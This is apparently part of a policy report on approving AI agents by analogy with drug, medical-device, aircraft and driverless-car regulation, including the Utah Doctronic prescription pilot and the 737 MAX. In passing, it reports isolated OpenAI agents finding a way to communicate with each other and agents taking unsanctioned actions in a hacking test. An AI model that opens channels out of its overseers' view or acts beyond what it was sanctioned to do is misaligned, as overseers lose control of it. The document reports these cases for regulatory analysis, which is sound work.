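Tuan and Sanyal make the strictest proposal. Their certificate covers one exact combination of the agent's code, its model and the formal description of its field that they use to generate the tests. It becomes void if any of these changes, and it expires after a set time even if none does. More autonomous agents would face more tests and a higher pass mark. Their pilot study didn't test these requirements, and some look far from being met. The certificate calls for tests that cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, but in the pilot their own method covered 48% on average.

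An example from a Vietnamese bank shows why small changes matter. The bank was trying out an agent that screened new customers for money laundering. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names. A reviewer who had checked only the model would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

The strict rule could be very burdensome, however. If the hospital's supplier updates its code every week and a review takes two weeks, the agent will never have a valid certificate. Feng and colleagues would also require renewal when an agent's tools, model, instructions or surroundings change, but they would allow a faster procedure if the change is minor and the argument for the earlier version still mostly holds.

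A regulator could decide whether a change is minor by checking it against the assumptions in the original case. For Design B, these would include that a clerk approves every payment and that the agent can't use the web. A change that breaks either assumption would need a full review, whereas a new layout for the approval screen might need only a quick test that clerks still catch forged invoices. This check might have missed the setting that removed accents, so the supplier should also rerun a fixed set of old tests after every update. That could take minutes, because a computer can run most of the tests.

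*Certified Safe* proposes looser rules for changes made after approval than for those made before it. A developer that fine-tunes a model while seeking approval must repeat a large sample of the tests. After approval, the developer can fine-tune the model to fix a newly discovered danger if it notifies the regulator, and the model normally stays in use while the developer repeats some tests. This is sensible for urgent repairs, since a pause might leave customers without the product or with the more dangerous version.

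Under the report's proposal, developers would not have to renew approvals on a regular schedule, because new models replace old ones so quickly. But the hospital's supplier might keep using a cheap old model for years, and new software can make an unchanged model more capable, as when an agent program runs a chatbot in a loop. The proposal therefore requires periodic tests using the latest techniques for as long as customers use the model, even if the developer has moved on to newer models.

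### Open weights

Renewal works only if someone can see that a system has changed and can withdraw the approved version. Neither is possible when a developer releases a model with open weights, which lets anyone download the numbers that make up the trained model. A user can fine-tune the model, give it new tools and let it run unattended. The old approval no longer describes the modified system, and the developer and the regulator may never know that the system exists. If later tests reveal a danger, the developer can publish a safer version but can't delete the copies that people already have.

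A regulator would therefore have to make one decision that covers whatever people might do with the model later. Aguirre would not exempt open models from the safety rules, and would have reviewers assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. *Certified Safe* similarly calls for testers to use every technique that users will have. If users can fine-tune the model, testers should fine-tune it too and look for the worst result.

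That helps, but testers have to stop at some point, and a determined group could keep retraining the model for months or use a method invented after the tests.

An open model would also have great difficulty meeting the conditions for RT-3. Its developer would need to include an off-switch that nobody could remove, although users would control both the software and the computer it runs on. Since most frontier models would probably be in RT-3, the scheme would in effect stop companies from publishing them. Aguirre would have reviewers assume that closed models will spread too, unless the developer gives very strong assurance that nobody can steal them.

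Rules for the finished system would still have some effect. If the hospital's supplier built Design C on a downloaded model, the rules could require it to get a certificate before connecting the agent to the hospital's bank account, and the hospital could refuse to buy an agent without one. But a fraudster using the same model to forge invoices wouldn't apply for a certificate.

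## What does the approval of drugs and medical devices teach?

Since 1938, companies have had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug in the United States. In 2023 the AI researcher Gary Marcus asked Congress for a similar regime for AI, and others have since proposed their own. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what makes the regime work for drugs and whether frontier models are similar enough to drugs for it to work for them too.

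### How the FDA got its veto

In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze. According to *Certified Safe*, it killed more than 100 people before the FDA could retrieve the rest.

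Selling an untested drug was legal. A 1906 law let the government remove some products from the market, but the FDA could seize this one only because Massengill had called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution", and "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol.

In 1938 Congress passed a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could go ahead unless the FDA objected within 60 days. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was weak and kept sending the application back as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The United States had 17 such births.

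In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also ended the automatic approval of drugs when the regulator missed its deadline. An AI law would have to specify what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline, because a requirement to justify a model's autonomy and generality would mean little if the developer could release the model whenever the reviewer ran out of time.

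The FDA then checked the effectiveness of the drugs it had cleared since 1938, and found that more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products didn't work as claimed. Patients had been accepting the side effects of those products without getting the promised benefits, which is a good reason to ask AI developers about benefits as well as dangers. A US company must show that its drug works, but it doesn't have to show that patients need it because they lack a safer one. Some countries have asked companies to show this need too.

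### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A new drug now goes through six steps:

1. Permission to test. The company tests the drug on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for trials in people. The FDA has 30 days to stop the trials from starting.
2. Phase I. The company gives the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose.
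3. Phase II. It gives the drug to as many as several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work.
4. Phase III. It gives the drug to hundreds or thousands of patients and usually compares them with others on a placebo or an existing treatment.
5. Decision. The company submits its data and the FDA's own scientists analyse them. The usual target is ten months, or six for drugs that could be a big improvement.
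6. Monitoring. The FDA collects reports of side effects. It can require more studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

Each phase of a drug trial exposes more people to the drug only after a smaller group has tolerated it. AI developers can similarly give a model to a few customers first, but no law requires them to wait for the results before giving it to everyone else.

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as the combination of required testing and a veto. The two powers reinforce each other, since companies follow the FDA's rules for trials because they know a badly run trial won't get their drug approved. Companies also want approval for their next drug, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. That incentive should be at least as strong in AI, where companies replace their best models much more often.

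Drug trials often measure a stand-in for what patients care about. For example, a cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink because finding out whether patients live longer would take years. Carpenter and Ezell note that most or all new drugs in some fields now get approval this way, and that experts still argue about whether they should. AI tests have the same weakness, because an agent's score on 1,000 practice invoices is a stand-in for how much money it will lose in a real hospital.

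### Approval for a stated use

The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, group of patients and dose, which appear on the label. To sell the drug for another condition, the company needs new evidence, usually from new trials.

Approval for a stated use doesn't confine a product to that use. Doctors can still prescribe an approved drug for something else, which is called off-label prescribing. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21% of prescriptions for common drugs in the US were off-label, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. Some off-label prescribing is good medicine, particularly for children and others whom companies rarely include in trials.

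Approving AI models for stated uses would give reviewers something definite to test and would discourage vague statements of purpose. A developer that listed "answering questions, writing, coding and using software tools" would need evidence for each of the four uses.

But off-label use is a bigger problem for AI than for drugs. A doctor who prescribes off-label has medical training, and can lose their licence or be sued by the patient. An accounts manager with no training in AI might decide that the hospital will also use Design C to pay staff expenses. A general agent may also go beyond its approved use while doing its job, for example by writing a program to search the hospital's files. So an approval for a stated use should come with technical limits that hold the system to that use. For example, the bank could reject payments to anyone who isn't on the supplier list.

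### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs. They doubted in 2024 that frontier AI met them, and some have improved since:

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | Yes, the molecule | Partly |
| Identifiable firms | Yes | Yes for those that train the largest models |
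| Measurable risks | Mostly | Only a few |
| Visible testing | Mostly | Partly |
| Visible development | Mostly | Only for large training runs |
| A suitable industry structure | Yes | Few firms, but little else |

Every patient on a drug takes the same molecule, so the FDA can pool data from thousands of patients. A fixed version of a model is also identifiable, but customers give it different tools and instructions. If Design C sends one hospital's money to a fraudster, it's hard to say how much this should worry another hospital whose agent uses the same model with different permissions.

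Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and laws such as SB 53 already single out the largest. The companies that build products on those models are much harder to keep track of. Carpenter and Ezell point out that these companies may also lack the expertise and inside information to test the models properly.

The biggest difference between drugs and AI is probably how well regulators can understand the risks. Drug regulators know that many drugs damage the liver, how to detect the damage and how to estimate its probability. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to many of the possible harms from AI, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests failed because they didn't include a severe enough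 fall in house prices.

Testers can now measure some failures. In July, AISI measured how often each model took unsanctioned actions, but only in one hacking exercise. OpenAI hadn't planned to measure whether its isolated agents would find a way to talk to each other, because it didn't expect them to.

A drug company has to register with the FDA before it starts a trial in people, so it can't easily run ten trials and mention only the best. AI developers now have to disclose more about their tests than they did in 2024, especially in the EU, but they can still run a test privately as often as they like before anyone outside the company knows about it.

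A regulator can find large training runs because they need huge data centres, but it can't easily find a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model. Secrecy is also more profitable in AI than in the drug industry. An unapproved drug is hard to sell because insurers won't cover it, whereas a developer can profit from an unapproved model by using it internally.

Drug regulation relies on doctors, pharmacists, insurers and courts to help control what happens to a drug after approval. AI has no comparable professions yet. Carpenter and Ezell also note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. No government has nearly that many people examining AI companies.

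Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and it created some of the conditions it depends on. For example, drug trials are visible partly because the law requires companies to register them. Lighter rules for AI, such as reporting requirements, could build similar knowledge. They acknowledge that under this gradual approach, a catastrophe could happen before the regulator has learned enough to prevent it.

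The conditions suit a finished product better than the model it is built on. Design C has a known supplier, a stated purpose and a main risk measurable in dollars. A regulator could probably put it through a drug-style approval process today, but the frontier model inside it would still need a different kind of review.

### Promises after approval

The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company does more studies afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments (31%) and had submitted another eight for review.

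Some of the missing studies may have been delayed rather than abandoned. But once a company is selling its drug, it can have more to lose than to gain from finishing a study, and the FDA is reluctant to withdraw a drug that helps patients because a study is late.

Five years is also a long time in AI, where most models from 2021 are already obsolete. If a developer promised to study how often clerks catch Design B's mistakes, the product might be retired before anyone noticed that the study hadn't been done. An approval that expires after a year would work better, because the developer would need the results to renew it.

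### Lives lost to delay and to haste

A regulator can cause deaths by approving a bad drug or by delaying a good one. It gets much more blame for the bad approval, since patients who die waiting for a drug rarely know that it could have saved them.

In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Dale Gieringer (1985) estimated that FDA delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, while its stricter standards saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives compared with those of other countries. The estimate of deaths varies widely because it depends on a few important drugs and on how quickly doctors would have prescribed them. It is also hard to count the people saved when companies dropped dangerous drugs that they knew would not be approved.

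Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster approval saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years, even if the law is blamed for every drug that companies submitted under it and later withdrew as unsafe. So a good deal of the delay came from a shortage of staff, and the FDA could approve drugs faster without dropping its requirements for evidence.

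Review deadlines can also compromise safety. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

A full set of trials doesn't guarantee safety either. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. Heart attacks are common in older people, so individual doctors could not easily see that the drug was causing more of them. An AI agent that slightly increased the number of misdirected payments would be hard to catch for the same reason.

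How much these figures matter for AI depends on the product. If Design C were delayed by six months, the hospital would lose about 1,000 hours of a clerk's time. Delaying a model that helps researchers find new antibiotics could lead to deaths, so it would make little sense to put both in the same queue.

### How the FDA handles medical AI

The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. As with drugs, the agency reviews the device for that intended use. It often requires less evidence than for a drug, since many devices only have to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

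This system has coped fairly well with narrow AI, even when the AI is autonomous. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist looking at them. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes its trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. IDx-DR detected 87% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. The stated use is narrow enough that a reviewer can tell what those numbers mean.

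US law also regulates software more strictly when it replaces a professional's judgement. Since 2016, some software that advises doctors has not counted as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that acts alone doesn't qualify for this exemption. This is close to a special rule for autonomy, although it assumes that doctors actually review the advice.

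Software changes much more often than a molecule does. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve some changes to medical devices in advance. A company submits a plan that describes each change, how the company will test it and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, as long as the device keeps the same intended use.

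The hospital's supplier could use a plan like this for Design B. In it, the supplier might list new invoice formats and commit to installing an update only if the system still reads 99% of a fixed set of test invoices correctly. Paying invoices without a clerk's approval wouldn't belong in the plan, because it changes what the system is for. Such a plan is more practical than voiding a certificate after every update, as Tuan and Sanyal propose, and more predictable than arguing each time about whether a change is minor.

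General-purpose language models fit the system badly. A chatbot that can discuss a patient's symptoms generally isn't a medical device unless its developer intends it for medical use. The FDA can infer that intent from advertising and other evidence, but under its rules, a company's knowledge that customers use its product in some other way isn't enough by itself to establish it. *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Decision Support* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) found that two popular models readily gave the kind of advice that would make a product a device, although the FDA hadn't authorised any language model for that purpose.

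A developer can therefore avoid review by claiming less for its model, even if the model can do just as much. A justification requirement based only on stated purposes would have the same loophole. To close it, the reviewer would also have to look at what a model can do and what people commonly use it for.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing staged autonomy in practice. A 2024 state law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend some rules so companies can try out AI products. In October 2025, the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions.

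The AI asks the patient questions, checks their prescription history and decides whether to renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new prescription or change a treatment. The agreement covers about 190 common drugs. It leaves out pain management drugs, ADHD drugs and injections, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review). A renewal costs the patient $4.

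Doctronic had to give reasons for this. In its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), it argues that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that renewals take up much of doctors' time. Its evidence of safety was weaker. Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which its AI chose the same treatment plan as the clinician 99.2% of the time. But urgent care is a different use from renewals, and a drug company couldn't get a heart drug approved with a trial in asthma.

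The pilot has three phases. In Phase 1, a clinician must authorise every renewal, which makes the system much like Design B. In Phase 2, the AI acts alone and clinicians check 10% of cases. In Phase 3, clinicians check a random sample, by which point the system is close to Design C.

Published accounts differ on when Phase 1 ends. Becker's says that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. HLTH (2026) puts the threshold at 250 refills in total. The Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review of the first 250 patients and retrospective review of the next 1,000. If the pilot covered 20 classes of medication, Becker's version would mean 5,000 reviewed prescriptions, compared with 250 in HLTH's.

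Even if doctors found no dangerous errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (at the 95% confidence level), or 120 dangerous errors in every 10,000 renewals. Reviewing 250 renewals in each drug class would help only if the AI made similar mistakes across the drugs in a class.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

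- The AI recommended 720 renewals. The first doctor agreed with about 655 of them.
- A second doctor looked at the others. About 22 of the 720 still had no doctor's support.
- The AI referred the other 280 requests to a doctor. Doctors thought it had been too cautious in about 87 of these.

These results are encouraging but probably overstate the AI's performance. The doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review. A second doctor looked at a renewal only when the first had doubts, so the second opinion could only improve the AI's score. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not notice an important question it had failed to ask. In May the state examined whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy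 Memorandum* (2026). Those records would give reviewers a more independent check.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. That would help some of the 87 patients whom the AI referred unnecessarily, but it would also change the system that the doctors had been checking. The state should restart the count of reviewed cases after a change like that, or agree on the change and its tests in advance, as the FDA does.

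The pilot has moved more slowly than its design suggested, and a clinician still had to authorise every renewal seven months after the launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said after about three months that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

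This order makes sense for safety but leaves the justification incomplete. The state could already use Phase 1 to measure how long patients wait for a doctor's authorisation and how many bad renewals the doctors stop. Doctronic will struggle to justify removing the doctor if the wait is ten minutes, but it will have a much better case if patients in rural counties wait three days.

The pilot also shows the risk of leaving people who know the field out of a review. The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after it was in place, and in April it called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused but later set up a joint working group with the board. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to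 intervene.

Some protections don't depend on reviewers. The office can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor. However, the state agreed not to discipline clinicians whose names appear on the AI's renewals if they have no direct contact with the patient. Licensing, which helps to limit off-label prescribing, therefore offers little protection here.

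Utah announced three more pilots in October 2026, this time with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one by August AI that covers refills, as Doctronic's does, and one by Expect Fitness that plans exercises for pelvic floor problems. The third, by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because its AI can prescribe certain acne drugs rather than only renew what a doctor has already chosen. All three start under clinicians' oversight, but Utah approved them before Doctronic's pilot had produced good evidence that patients benefit when doctors are less involved.

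## What does the certification of aircraft and driverless cars teach?

A drug regulator learns how dangerous a drug is mainly from trials in which people take it. An aviation regulator can't wait for test aircraft to crash, so it requires the manufacturer to explain the design and work out what happens when parts fail. Regulators of driverless cars combine testing with explanation and also limit where a car may drive itself.

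### How an airliner gets its certificate

In the United States, a new airliner needs a type certificate, with which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design. *Certified Safe* modelled its scheme for AI on this process, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Application. The manufacturer describes the design. It has five years to finish the process for a large airliner, or it may have to meet newer rules.
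2. Certification basis. The FAA and the manufacturer settle which rules the design must meet, normally those in force on the date of the application.
3. Certification plan. For each rule, the manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance, for example by calculation, laboratory test, simulator or flight.
4. Showing compliance. The manufacturer does the work, and the FAA or people acting for it check the results. The FAA's own pilots also fly the aircraft.
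5. Certificate. The FAA approves the design along with its operating limits. Every aircraft the manufacturer builds must then match the design.
6. Service. The manufacturer reports failures, and the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet.

If a design has a novel or unusual feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA adds special conditions to the certification basis. In 2007 it wrote some for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, because the existing rules dealt with older types of battery. Boeing calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries did so within nine days. Deborah Hersman, then chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), pointed out that the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. At Boeing's calculated rate, fewer than 0.01 incidents would have been expected by then.

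So special conditions force a manufacturer to deal with a new feature, but they don't guarantee that the manufacturer's estimates are correct or require it to show that the aircraft needs the feature. Boeing had to show that the batteries were safe enough, but not that a heavier, better understood battery would have been inadequate.

### One in a billion

The FAA tolerates frequent failures if they do little harm and demands that dangerous ones be extremely rare. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits for airliners:

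| Severity | What the failure could do | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from dividing an overall target. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from less than one accident in 10 million hours and assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause an accident. Each condition can therefore contribute at most a hundredth of that rate, or one accident in a billion hours.

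No manufacturer could confirm that figure with test flights. A billion hours is about 114,000 years for one aircraft, and even 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need 274 years. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often those failures would combine. Suppose an aircraft loses control only if two sensors fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the sensors will fail together once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit.

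The calculation is correct only if the sensors fail independently. If a lightning strike that destroys both sensors happens once in 10 million hours, the true failure rate is about 1,000 times the calculated one. The FAA therefore has a second rule that doesn't involve probability. The manufacturer must assume that any single part will fail, however reliable it is, and show that the result wouldn't be catastrophic. Under this rule, failures that could share a cause count as one failure.

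Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't measure a failure rate for it as they can for a pump. For complex systems, the FAA also relies on development assurance, in which the manufacturer writes down what the system must do, checks that those requirements are right, and shows that the finished system meets them. The FAA describes its numerical limits as guidelines, and generally doesn't consider calculation alone enough to show that a catastrophe is sufficiently improbable.

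### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. In some manoeuvres the engines pushed the nose up too far, and the controls didn't feel as smooth as the rules required. Engineers first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these didn't solve the problem. Boeing then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots.

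MCAS started out with little authority. Dominic Gates and Mike Baker reported in *The Seattle Times* in 2019 that the first version acted only in an extreme high-speed manoeuvre. It needed two separate signals, a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a strong G-force, and it could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the G-force signal was no use. The new version relied on a single angle sensor, could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, and could act repeatedly.

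A review team from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions examined how this passed certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes MCAS as changing from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive" while some of the certification documents stayed the same.

Boeing could keep the single sensor because of the severity classes in the table: a single failure is allowed to cause a "major" problem, but not a "catastrophic" one. According to a 2019 NTSB report, Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would promptly correct it. Boeing had reason to doubt this assumption. In 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing never gave that result to the FAA,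 and no rule specifically required it to, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

That report, by the committee's Democratic staff, also describes a meeting in 2013 at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as new would have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older function called speed trim. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money.

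On 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved the stronger MCAS at 8 a.m. Just over three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who granted the request didn't know about the redesign. The committee couldn't establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

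Boeing says it hid nothing and that its employees repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review partly supports this, as it found that the FAA wasn't completely unaware of MCAS. But separate groups at the FAA each received fragments of the information, and nobody there put them together. The review team thinks that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, the agency would probably have required a separate paper on it. That paper would probably have revealed that the tail could overpower the pilots' controls.

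The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing's employees. This is normal in aviation, because regulators can't employ an expert on every component, and the review team didn't think delegation was unsafe in itself. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing was short of experienced engineers, and the team heard of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who did the checks. One of these employees approved the plan to describe MCAS as part of speed trim. In December 2015 another asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the final design still relied on a single sensor.

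In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight led MCAS to keep pushing the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a function needed to control the aircraft or changes its path or speed. They must explain what the system is for, how it works and how it can fail. The act also gives the FAA a say in which of the manufacturers' employees may do checks on the agency's behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees.

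The disclosure rule is close to a special rule for autonomy, and developers of AI agents could follow it fairly easily. They would list every action the agent can take without a person's command, how far each action can go, and how often the agent can repeat it. A regulator would review the agent again whenever an item on the list grew. Under this rule, a regulator would probably have noticed the increase in MCAS's limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

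A necessity test might also have helped if it was detailed enough. Boeing could probably have shown that the MAX needed some system to smooth its handling. It would have had more trouble explaining why that system had to rely on one sensor when the aircraft already carried two, or why it had to keep acting after the pilots had pulled the nose back up.

### Flying with one pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise on long flights while the other flies alone. In Europe, a large airliner must have at least two pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether flights could be as safe with this change as they are today. The study concluded in 2025 that this "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits.

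It was a study and not a ruling, since no manufacturer had applied for approval. Still, it shows what happens when the burden of proof falls on those who want to remove a person. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, went through the jobs that the second pilot does and looked for something that could replace each one:

- Noticing that the other pilot is ill. A colleague takes about 90 seconds on average, according to a simulator study. Cameras and heart monitors aren't yet as reliable, particularly if the pilot is only partly incapacitated.
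- Checking the other pilot's decisions. Software can check some predictable tasks, but not all of them. In one simulator session, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake lasted until the second pilot came back.
- Helping in an emergency. A pilot who has just woken up may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes.

They also considered more basic problems, such as toilet breaks. The pilot would be alone and unable to leave the seat for two to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

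There was fairly little evidence of danger. Crews in the simulator handled an engine fire no worse soon after one pilot had been woken, though the experiment had few participants. The manufacturers hadn't supplied details of the systems meant to help the lone pilot, so the researchers couldn't estimate how well they would work. The missing information counted against the proposal, as it would under a justification requirement.

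The study also touched on whether the change is needed. Rutten and colleagues went through an airline's costs and found that most would stay the same. They expected no savings from longer working days for pilots, because they assumed that the legal limits on flying time wouldn't change. Airlines would also need new equipment, procedures and training. If that is right, passengers would take on a new risk for very little benefit, though the manufacturers presumably expect the limits to change eventually.

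AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) called the result "not unexpected", because EASA had already said that cockpits would have to change first. EASA now wants manufacturers to develop the new technology and use it in cockpits that still have two pilots. It would consider removing one pilot only after the technology had proved beneficial there.

The supplier of Design C, the system that pays the hospital's invoices on its own, could do the same thing. For six months, the system and a clerk would each decide which invoices to pay. The clerk would not see the system's decisions, and the hospital would act only on the clerk's. The supplier could then compare their mistakes. This would be a fairer test than having the clerk approve the system's drafts, since people who see a draft tend to accept it.

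### Machine learning in aircraft

Machine learning is difficult for aviation regulators because development assurance starts from written requirements. An engineer can trace each line of ordinary flight software to the requirement it serves, but not the millions of numbers in a neural network, because those are produced by training.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts applications by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems act largely on their own. The paper's detailed guidance covers only the first two levels. EASA's first proposal for formal AI standards in aviation, released in November 2025, also covers only Levels 1 and 2.

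EASA proposes "learning assurance" in place of tracing code. Suppose a company wants approval for a network that finds the runway in camera images. It would first define the conditions the network must handle, such as distance, light, weather and kinds of runway. It would then show that the training and test data cover those conditions, that the network performs well enough across them, and that the aircraft can detect when it has left them. The network can't keep learning in service, because it would no longer be the network that was approved.

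The FAA has gone less far. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan rather than a set of requirements. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. It also suggests gaining experience with low-risk uses before moving to riskier ones.

Both agencies are therefore allowing autonomy gradually, and the method works because each network performs one task. The company can list the conditions in which a camera will look for a runway and check its training data against that list. The developer of the model in Designs B and C has no comparable list, because the model could receive almost any text.

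### Where a car may drive itself

The engineering body SAE International uses the term "operational design domain" (here shortened to "operating domain") to mean the conditions in which a car can drive itself. These conditions can include the area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. For example, a robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city at up to 45 miles an hour, except in snow or thick fog.

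A car's real autonomy depends heavily on its domain. At SAE's Level 3, the car drives itself within its domain but can ask a person to take over. At Level 4, it must bring itself to a safe stop without help if something goes wrong. Level 5 is the same, except that the car can drive wherever a person could.

Three sets of rules use the idea differently:

| Rules | What they approve | Standard of safety |
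|---|---|---|
| California's permits | A company's vehicles, one stage at a time | The company certifies that they are safe for public roads |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A self-driving feature, with a company responsible for how it drives | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | A system that drives in a motorway lane | Avoids crashes that a competent and careful driver would avoid |

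In California, a driverless-car company first tests with a driver in the car, then without one, and finally deploys its cars to the public. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a separate permit for each of these three main stages, and a robotaxi company also needs the state utilities commission's permission to carry passengers. To get a deployment permit, the company must state the operating domain and certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside it, so stating the limit in the instructions isn't enough.

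However, the DMV doesn't test the cars, and for years it set no minimum amount of driving for a stage. In April 2025 it proposed 50,000 miles per stage for ordinary cars. That would be enough driving to catch a car that struggles with traffic lights, but not to measure how often the car kills someone, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each traffic death.

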